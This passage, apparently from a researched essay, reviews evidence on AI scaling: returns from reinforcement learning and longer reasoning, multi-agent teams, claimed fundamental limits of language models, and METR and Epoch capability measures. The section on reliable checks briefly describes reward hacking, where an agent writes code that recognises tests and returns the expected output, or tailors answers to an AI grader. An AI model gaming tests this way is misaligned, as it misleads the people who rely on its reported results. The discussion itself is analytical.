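Other data from OpenAI roughly agree. In a later chart, the scores of o1 and its successor o3 rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much of this training as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3. The 10,000-fold figure is a generous rounding. A literal reading of the o1 chart gives an increase of about 4,300-fold, and a literal reading of the later chart gives about 7,400-fold.

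Reinforcement learning was good value at first, which Ord attributes to its low starting point. If it added 1% to the cost of pretraining o1, using ten times as much for o3 would add only 10%, for a gain equal to that from tripling the length of every answer. It stops being good value once it costs as much as pretraining, which a chart from xAI suggested had happened with Grok 4 in July 2025. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

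Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a million-fold, and that they might increase it another 10- or 100-fold. By his rough conversion, a million-fold increase gives about the same boost as a hundredfold increase in pretraining, the step between early generations of GPT. Repeating the million-fold increase from Grok 4's level would take about five years of the world's electricity. He concluded that most further gains from reasoning models would have to come from longer answers, which cost money every time someone asks a question. In his view, longer answers also give a model more time without making it more intelligent.

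Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but objects that the data are limited, since the slopes come from a few points on charts without full labels. Ord found a version of the o1 charts that marks relative compute, so the hundredfold range is reliable, but all his training curves come from one company and one competition. Epoch AI also points to an experiment in which a better training algorithm gave more than twice the slope of GRPO, though with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning more efficient while it was a small part of the total cost, so there was probably room for improvement.

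Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000-fold increase to a 100-fold one. But if reinforcement learning already made up half the training cost, a 100-fold increase would still multiply the total cost by about 50. The objection therefore weakens his estimate more than his conclusion that cheap growth in this kind of training was nearly over.

Epoch AI's other objection concerns the cost of long answers. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance generally falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. At the fastest rate, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $500 two years later. The trend may overstate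 progress, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work. Even so, it suggests that the cost of long answers is more likely to delay progress than to block it. Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's return to very large runs with GPT-6 has since undercut that assumption.

### Where longer answers stop helping

Ord's rule of 20% to 80% fits some tests much better than others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, let each model submit any number of answers and had it summarise its earlier work when its memory filled up. They ran every task ten times, and in half the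 runs they told the model whether each answer was right. The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest token budget that evaluators normally allow and the one in this study.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
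| TerminalBench | Tasks at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Ord's rule amounts to 30 points for every tenfold increase. Scores rose about 12 points on FrontierMath with a tenfold increase, about 12 on Humanity's Last Exam with a nearly 80-fold increase, and almost not at all on HealthBench with a more than 600-fold increase. The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already generous.

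All six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget, but all six were still improving on TerminalBench at the limit. All ten models in a related set of hacking exercises were also still improving, even at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early while later ones mostly kept gaining, though the test had only twelve problems. Most curves for Humanity's Last Exam flattened between the usual budget and the limit, and SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

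A curve can also flatten either because a model is stuck or because it has already done most of the task. In a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving because it could get no further, while the much newer Mythos Preview stopped improving after it had completed most of the steps.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving them more consistently. The newer models used fewer tokens on some benchmarks but not on others. Some of the progress between generations appears only when a model can use more tokens, so a test with a small token budget can miss it.

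Mathematics also stands out when researchers compare models with the same pretraining compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 versions of language models, mostly ones that anybody can download. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a ceiling, the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. On four of six benchmarks, the ceiling fitted to older models also held for newer ones. Larger models still scored higher on these four, but the score that developers could get from a given amount of pretraining levelled off. In competition mathematics, the ceiling kept rising. By the end of the period, a model with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94% on the mathematics test but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge.

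The leaderboard whose procedure the study followed scores those four tests by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so the model never writes out any working. The other two tests, mathematics and following instructions, let it write freely, and the ceiling moved only on those two. The result is therefore good evidence that reasoning training does little for what a model knows or can answer instantly, but much weaker evidence about what the same models could do with time to think. It does not prove that better training after pretraining helps only with mathematics.

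### New ability, or ability that was already there?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat its successful attempts, so it may only draw out abilities the model gained in pretraining. If so, the gains would end once developers had drawn out all of those abilities.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when each had hundreds. This suggests that training reduced the number of attempts the models needed to find solutions they could already produce, but also narrowed the range of solutions they tried.

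Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia got a different result soon afterwards. They trained a small model for much longer, on a wider mix of problems, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the original model had failed at every attempt. The gains tended to be largest where the original model had been weakest. The algorithm learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, but a model can learn useful steps on easier problems and later combine them to solve one it never could before.

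Results from 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning gives models new abilities, but they do not settle the matter. Epoch AI, though sceptical of some of Ord's other claims, agrees with him that longer answers account for much of the benefit. But it says that reinforcement learning has also let models do tasks, including many long software tasks, that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute. Zhang and colleagues found that on knowledge tests, models straight from pretraining come close to the best models with further training, but in mathematics they fall far short. Both sides would expect that gap, because a model can have an ability but rarely use it. McFadyen's team found that newer models solved tasks that older ones had failed in several attempts with very large budgets. But the newer models may also have been pretrained differently, and the older ones had far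 fewer attempts than the hundreds in Yue's experiment.

The distinction matters less for long tasks. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time will solve it about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem more than a third of the time. In a sense the original model could already produce the solution, but nobody could have found it by running that model. Reasoning models have also proved mathematical results that no person had written down, so pretraining cannot have given them only a store of finished solutions.

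The evidence suggests that short reinforcement learning runs on familiar kinds of problem mostly make a model's existing abilities more reliable, while longer runs on varied problems seem to add to those abilities. A better pretrained model would help in both cases, because it would solve more of the problems at least occasionally.

### Why a reliable check matters

Both training and repeated attempts depend on telling good answers from bad ones. If a checker passes a wrong answer, the algorithm reinforces whatever produced it. A programming agent can earn full marks by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected output. When another language model marks the answers, the model in training can learn to write answers that get high marks, even if they are wrong.

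McFadyen's team measured how much it helps a model to have its answers checked while it works. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added about 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and about 9 when it was not. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so an imperfect judge is still useful.

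Much less is known about whether skills learned on checkable problems carry over to tasks whose answers can't be reliably checked. There is good reason to expect some transfer, since splitting a problem into parts and looking for mistakes should help a doctor or a lawyer as well as a mathematician. On HealthBench, which uses marking criteria written by physicians, newer models solved somewhat more tasks. But they became no more consistent at the tasks they could solve, whereas consistency improved on all the other benchmarks in that analysis. Medical answers may depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. The lack of a reliable check also makes progress harder to measure, as well as harder to achieve. The language model that marked the answers may have failed to recognise better ones, in which case the models improved more than their scores did.

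Developers are trying to widen the range of tasks whose results they can check. According to Epoch AI, much of the work since o1 and o3 has gone into extending reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and programming. Some dangerous skills, such as hacking, are already easy to check, because an agent either breaks into a computer or doesn't. Success at winning people's trust over several years, or at running a government, is slower and harder to judge. Reinforcement learning should therefore improve hacking sooner than political strategy, unless general reasoning carries over to other tasks better than the evidence so far shows.

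### Many agents at once

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that using a million agents instead of one would finish many problems sooner but probably wouldn't solve much harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains in difficulty shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop altogether. Forecasts of runaway progress assume far larger gains, and the gap becomes enormous when he extends the curves to a billion agents. Naam concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like and that better ways of dividing the work could change his conclusion.

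Several other results support him. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Lin (2026) gave single agents and teams the same tools and tests, and at most one of six team designs beat the single agent. The other five scored about 3 to 11 points lower and cost more relative to their accuracy. The comparison used GPT-4.1, which was old by then. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports large gains from teams on tasks that split easily into parts, but diminishing returns or losses on tasks where each step depends on the one before.

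In tests by McFadyen's team, newer models also tended to benefit less from independent attempts. The team divided a fixed number of tokens among ten attempts instead of spending them all on one, and counted the best result. This raised the score by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 to 6 on the other three benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten attempts than with one.

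The best reply to Naam is that agents working separately waste most of what they learn. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents share notes and results through a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team solved about as many as a group four times its size whose agents worked independently, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Teams reliably solved some problems that no single agent could. In another test, four agents together wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits. The previous record was 2,461 bytes, and the best agent working alone needed 3,160.

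These teams did better only with plenty of compute and a clear measure of progress. Without those conditions, independent agents could do better, so teamwork, like training, depends on a good way to check progress. In the puzzle experiment, five agents working together did about as well as 33 working separately, but they still solved only about 8% of the puzzles. Needing far fewer agents helps, but it doesn't remove diminishing returns unless the advantage keeps growing in much larger teams. Neither Park and colleagues nor Naam has evidence about a million agents, and Naam's billion-agent curve extends far beyond any experiment.

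How much a team of agents helps may also depend on the model. When Anthropic had coordinated groups of agents look for security flaws in software, the group running Mythos Preview found 266, compared with 41 for the group running Opus 4.8. Many teams so far have used written instructions to tell each agent its role. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that this will change as developers train agents to cooperate, which could make results from older teams a poor guide to how well future teams will perform.

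The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving quickly. He also mentions OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people credit that solution to a large swarm of agents. One success doesn't show how much each extra agent contributed, but it counts against any claim that swarms are useful only for speed. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that a million copies of a weak model would amount to a superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to doubt the same of a million copies of a model that is already close to the best human researchers.

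## Whether language models have limits that scale cannot remove

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 AI researchers. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across the full range of mental work. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model six months earlier. Since then results have come quickly, especially in mathematics. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, in ten days of November 2026. People still chose the problems and supplied the opening strategies.

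These results do not show that the 76% were wrong. They were answering a question about scaling the AI that existed at the time, and much of the progress since has come from training methods that developers had barely begun to use. A researcher could also have answered "unlikely" while expecting human-level AI to come from some other approach, as LeCun does. But the survey is now a poor guide to what language models can do. Better evidence comes from examining five specific defects that critics think more computing power would not fix: mathematical limits on any model, errors about rare facts, the inability to keep learning after training, dependence on human writing, and a weak grasp of the physical world.

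### Proofs that every model must fail

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) proves that no language model can be entirely free of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Its first theorem applies to any list of models that a computer could generate, provided that each model always returns an answer. For any such list, there is a set of right answers that a program could compute and that every model on the list fails to match at least once.

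The proof starts by numbering the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, and numbering all possible questions the same way. It then defines the right answer to question 0 as something other than what model 0 answers, the right answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 answers, and so on. Every model therefore fails on the question that shares its number. A similar everyday example is the question "Will you answer no to this question?", which people can't get right either, because replying "no" makes "yes" the right answer and vice versa.

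The theorem is true but weak. The questions may be ones nobody wants to ask, because the proof defines the right answers in terms of the models' replies. Some program outside the list answers them all correctly. The proof also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because it treats every reply except the right answer as a failure. The theorem therefore rules out a model that is always correct, but it doesn't show that any model must make things up.

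Another theorem in the same paper rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a model got only finitely many of these cases wrong, an engineer could add a table of corrections and have the program that Turing proved impossible. Every model must therefore get infinitely many cases wrong. The same is true of every other computer program, with or without tools, and of people, unless human thought does something that no computer can. Programmers still write working software because they only need to know whether their own programs stop.

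Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, asks how much failure to expect on a given task. Call the input *X* and the right answer *Y*. *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the input, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the amount of that uncertainty that the input removes. The reliability ceiling is the ratio of the two:

*R*\* = *I*(*X*;*Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

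Majumdar's theorem is that no model, however large, can resolve a greater share of the uncertainty than *R*\*. It assumes that the model has no access to whatever determines the right answer except through the input. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely diseases, which is two bits of uncertainty, and the medical notes rule out two of them, which removes one bit. *R*\* is then 0.5, and the same limit applies to a doctor with the same notes. Adding the result of a blood test that identifies the disease would raise the limit to 1 for both.

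The ceiling is already 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs, because the problem determines the answer. It stays below 1 for creative writing, where the right answer depends partly on taste. Majumdar compared the top five scores on various benchmarks to see where progress had levelled off. Where it had, scores were nearly perfect on mathematics tests with exact checkers but well short of the maximum on most writing tests. Human writers can't please every reader either, and neither paper's theorem puts a model's limit below the human level. The tasks with a ceiling of 1 include the mathematics and programming at which models have improved fastest.

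### Rare facts

Mohsin and colleagues have a more practical result about facts that follow no pattern. If a model must learn *m* yes-or-no facts, each as arbitrary as a coin toss, learning some of them doesn't help with the rest, so the number of training examples must grow at least as fast as *m*. Their formula also makes this number grow steeply with the accuracy required. That looks too pessimistic if the examples contain no mistakes, since one correct example is enough to establish a fact. But a larger model still won't know an obscure person's birthday if the training text never mentions it.

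The usual marking schemes discourage models from admitting that they don't know an answer. If a test gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that guesses a birthday gains a mark about once in 365 attempts and never loses one. Mohsin and colleagues list this kind of scoring among the causes of hallucination. Developers could reduce such guessing by penalising wrong answers, even if the model learned no new facts.

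People remember far fewer arbitrary facts than language models do, but they manage by looking things up. A model with a search engine can do the same, which in Majumdar's terms raises the ceiling by adding to the input. The search has to find the right page, and Mohsin's team warns that wider searches bring in more irrelevant material. Even so, difficulty with rare facts limits what a model knows unaided much more than what it can accomplish.

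### Learning that lasts

The lack of lasting learning is harder to overcome. Once developers release a model, its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can use what somebody tells it during a conversation, because those words are in its context window (the text it can read at once), but the next conversation starts without them. Even a larger model, if its parameters are fixed, doesn't improve over a year of use the way an employee improves over a year in a job.

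Further training on one task can damage a model's performance on others, because the same parameters serve many tasks. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting. Majumdar derives that further training on one task shifts a model's capacity away from others, and that the damage is greatest where the outputs of the two tasks are least similar in structure. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old training material in with the new, but this takes extra computing power.

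The other remedy is to give the model a written memory instead of changing its parameters. An agent can save notes to a file and read them later, as the agents in the experiments by Park's team did with a shared folder. This works less well as the notes grow, because models use long contexts less effectively than their advertised size suggests. Crowding is one of several reasons Mohsin and colleagues give. A model's attention mechanism divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens in view. If the relevant token scores higher than each of *n* others by a margin *m*, its share is *e*^*m* / (*e*^*m* + *n*). To keep half the weight on that token, the margin must equal the natural logarithm of *n*, which is about 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. Going from a thousand tokens to a million therefore only doubles the required margin, so crowding makes long memories harder to use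 but not impossible.

Notes also work better for recording facts and decisions than for teaching skills, just as a person can't learn to play the violin from a page of instructions. Developers can train new skills into the next model, and they release one every few months. Together, notes and regular retraining give AI systems a slow and clumsy way to retain what they learn. It is unclear whether this is enough for work that takes years.

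### Human writing as a ceiling

LeCun rejects scale as a route to superintelligence, and in the podcast *EP20* (2025) he also dismissed synthetic data, hiring thousands of people to coach models, and new tweaks to reinforcement learning. "It's just never going to work," he said. One common argument for this view is that a model trained to predict what people write can at best write as well as people do.

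Predicting text can be harder than writing it. A chemist runs an experiment and writes down the result. A model that has read only the description of the method has to predict that result, and a model that did this perfectly would know more chemistry than the chemist. No model will come close to perfect prediction, but the training target doesn't stop progress at the human level. Reinforcement learning isn't tied to human text, and no human text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy.

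### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun's better argument concerns what text leaves out. In Davos in January, he said that language models have succeeded "because language is easy" (Fortune, 2026). They can pass the bar exam and write code, but we still have no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. At a conference in Paris in July, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

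This is shaky as a comparison of quantities. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her eyes send her brain two megabytes a second, which is only a rough assumption, she has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is equivalent to about 29 trillion tokens of text, or a tenth of the 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated to be available. The difference in kind between a child's experience and text matters more. People seldom write down that a cup falls when you let go of it, and a child who drops one also learns what her own action caused.

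LeCun wants to replace language models with world models, which predict what would happen next given the present state of the world and a possible action. In a talk that Brown University reported, he explained that a system can plan by trying out many sequences of actions inside the model and picking the one whose predicted result comes closest to the goal. His company, AMI Labs, wants to make the predictions in an abstract summary of a scene instead of pixel by pixel, so that the system doesn't have to guess how every leaf on a tree will move. LeCun told Gamble that language models have no real ability to search for an answer, and that writing out a chain of reasoning is a very inefficient way to approach it.

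His point about search is now weaker than his point about the physical world. A program that runs a language model many times and keeps the attempts that pass a check is searching, and such searches have found new proofs, though inefficiently. The best reply on the physical world comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He points out in *Import AI 476* (2026) that many people expected visual reasoning to require separate world models, yet language models that also take in images and video can already do a good deal of it. Clark's evidence is a new benchmark, though its creators emphasise how badly the models do on it.

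### Humanity's Sixth Sense

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested whether models can work out what a scene implies but does not show. The test's 522 questions, 288 about still images and 234 about silent video clips, cover time and cause, physical space, social situations, and patterns. The startup Elorian built the test with the data company Scale AI. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes one question that asks whether two more books would fit on a shelf and another that asks which way the wind is blowing a flag. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash got both wrong on all three attempts.

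Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and reviewers rejected any that needed expert knowledge, could be answered at once from a close-up, or had a disputable answer. Only 15% passed all three rounds of review. Models reply in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 marks a reply correct only if it meets every point on a list of requirements. Two judges from other companies agreed with its marks more than 95% of the time. Twenty people scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%. It scored only 6.6% when the researchers hid the pictures, so it was not simply guessing from the wording.

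In about 53% of the failures, the model had misread something visible, such as the size of an object or the way a person was facing. Another 41% involved something it had to infer, such as a motive, and only 5% came from faulty logic. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. When Guo's team raised Astra's reasoning effort by one level, its score on questions about what had happened before the scene fell from 64% to 50%.

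Tools helped more. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.8% in a single pass and 51.3% inside Claude Code, a harness that let it inspect the images again. The best combination of model and harness reached 59.3%. Across the four combinations tested, a second look reduced missed clues from 154 to 110. Errors about depth, in which a model assumes that objects overlapping in the picture are lined up in space, fell only from 102 to 101.

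A gap of about 40 points is good evidence that current models lack an ability that nearly every adult has, as LeCun would predict. It is much weaker evidence that language models can never acquire it, because successive versions of the same models have been improving:

| Model family | Earlier version | Score | Later version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (Anthropic) | 4.8 | 23.5% | 5.5 | 44.6% |
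| GPT Sol (OpenAI) | 5.6 | 30.0% | 6.1 | 46.6% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 1.2 | 24.5% | 1.3 | 37.4% |
| Gemini Flash (Google) | 3.5 | 32.6% | 3.8 | 41.6% |

The gap also isn't enough to identify its cause. A model may lack a world model, or it may not see enough. Astra's score on the video questions rose by 17.9 points when the researchers showed it up to 500 frames of each clip instead of 10. A low score is also weak evidence about abilities that don't depend on sight, since blind people would fail this test too and many of them write excellent software. The result matters most for robots and other systems that have to act in a physical space.

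Models do far better on easier questions but still make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, such as one asking how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly, but on average they got all four prompts in a related group right only 85.8% of the time. Most of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. As in the harder test, the models struggled mainly with pictures, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

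### Marcus on mathematics and Newport on missing ideas

Two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, but argued that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had guided Claude for months. They also relied on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it.

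Marcus counts Lean as symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by exact rules, and he doubts that anything similar can help as much in biology, business or robotics. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which astonished people but led to little else. He has long argued for hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic programs. Case and Danger give a small demonstration of this in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, which has no neural network, solved 13% of a public set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. When they combined it with a leading neural solution, the hybrid scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard, better than either alone.

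The best reply to Marcus is that such hybrids already exist, and language models do most of the creative work in them. Lean can reject a false step, but it doesn't come up with ideas for the next step. Alpöge said that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. Marcus also complained that the proof ran to 250,000 pages, but three days later a 76,000-line version appeared, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed with his own computer checks.

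His doubt about other fields has held up better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Much office work has no automatic checker like Lean, so success in mathematics is only weak evidence about it.

Newport doesn't say which key innovations are missing, which makes his claim hard to test. AI companies expect their own models to help find whatever is needed, and he dismisses that as an old futurist trope. He also stresses that AI is much more than language models, which have very little to do with the systems that play games, study proteins and drive cars.

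The most relevant evidence against Newport comes from TasteVal, a benchmark that Clark describes. It measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results on eight tasks typical of AI development. Claude Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by 24 experts, at about a thirtieth of their average cost. However, the researchers had chosen the problems in advance, so the result shows skill at pursuing a given question and is little evidence that the model can find the kind of new idea Newport means. His point about the breadth of AI also makes his conclusion less reassuring, because a company whose language models stopped improving could add other methods to them.

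### A model alone and a system built around it

Most of these limits apply to a language model without a harness. Such a model can't look up a birthday, remember last week's work or check a proof by exact rules. To show that a whole AI system has the same limits, a critic would have to show that no search engine, notebook, proof checker, camera or second model could make up for them. The theorem based on Turing's work does apply to whole systems, but also to people.

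Majumdar's mathematics supports the distinction. Relevant outside information raises the limit on how well a model can do a task, and a perfect checker used occasionally can reduce the errors that build up as a model writes. But perfect checkers are rare outside mathematics and programming, and extra parts have drawbacks. On the visual test, Claude Opus 5 used about 44,000 tokens of reasoning per question inside its harness, compared with about 2,900 in a single pass. Some agents abandoned a correct first impression after further reasoning.

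The most plausible remaining limits on whole systems are in learning skills on the job and judging depth from pictures. Adding tools has not yet solved either problem, but nobody has proved that it can't. Even if LeCun is right that a language model will never understand the physical world by itself, the companies he criticises could still benefit from his work. If AMI Labs builds a good world model, a developer could connect a language model to it, much as Alpöge connected Claude to Lean.

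## What measured progress shows up to late 2026

If any of these limits were already holding language models back, their measured progress should be slowing. A single test can't show this, because models soon answer nearly everything right and the score stops rising. Researchers therefore rely on two broader measures, one based on the length of the tasks a model can do and the other on its results across dozens of tests.

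### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures a model's capability by its time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people needed one, two and four hours, the task would count as two hours long. METR then runs a model six times on every task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

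*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is 50% whatever the value of β.

On its original tasks, METR measured a 50% horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The model's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdko, a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, noted that month. Those two points put β at about 0.8, and the resulting curve predicts success on about 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones. Extrapolated to 99% success, the curve gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could change the result. Even so, the example shows that a 50% horizon is much longer than the tasks a user could safely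 leave unchecked.

To get a confidence interval, METR draws random samples of its tasks and the model's runs on them, fits the curve to each sample, and keeps the middle 95% of the results. For GPT-5, the interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes. In January 2026, METR changed its set of tasks, and its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose to 214 minutes.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, some of which a model completes more reliably than others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

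### From two seconds to more than half a day

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. For later models, the table shows the figures METR (2026) published after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228.

| Model | Released | Time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
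| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so these numbers are approximate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had added no newer models by August.

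METR found that the horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days for models released since 2023, and every 89 days for those released since 2024. That is growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. The old tasks had given longer doubling times for the two recent periods, 165 and 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models, which made the trend steeper. Progress sped up on both sets of tasks, but how much depends on which tasks METR included.

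### The longest tasks are running out

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. The longest task takes about 30 hours, according to Todd. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, where the fitted curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of results. *How to game the METR plot* notes that a model could score much higher by getting a few of these right through luck or overfitting (training that fits the test too closely to help elsewhere).

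This may be why the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has widened. The 50% horizon was about 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon for GPT-5, and about 14 times as long for Opus 4.6, though METR describes their long-run trends as very similar. The 80% horizon is now the more reliable measure, since METR has more tasks of around an hour than of around a day. Todd expected Mythos to reach about six hours at 80% and about 40 hours at 50%, which is longer than any task in the set.

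Researchers ran into the same problem in September with a related measure, the length of task that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests used, so the researchers had to add imaginary harder tests before they could fit a sensible curve. With three imaginary tests, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, they estimated a horizon of 43 minutes, with an interval from 10 minutes to about 5 hours. The estimate depends heavily on what they assumed about the imaginary tests.

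### One score from many tests

Ordinary benchmarks have the same weakness. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Chinchilla took, and Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that differences this small could be due to chance. Someone who looked only at MMLU would conclude that progress had stopped two years ago. GPT-6 Astra also came close to full marks on two newer tests, scoring 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI. Benchmarks usually saturate in this way within one to three years.

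The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by linking old tests to new ones through the models that took both. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all three together from published scores, then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a higher α. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

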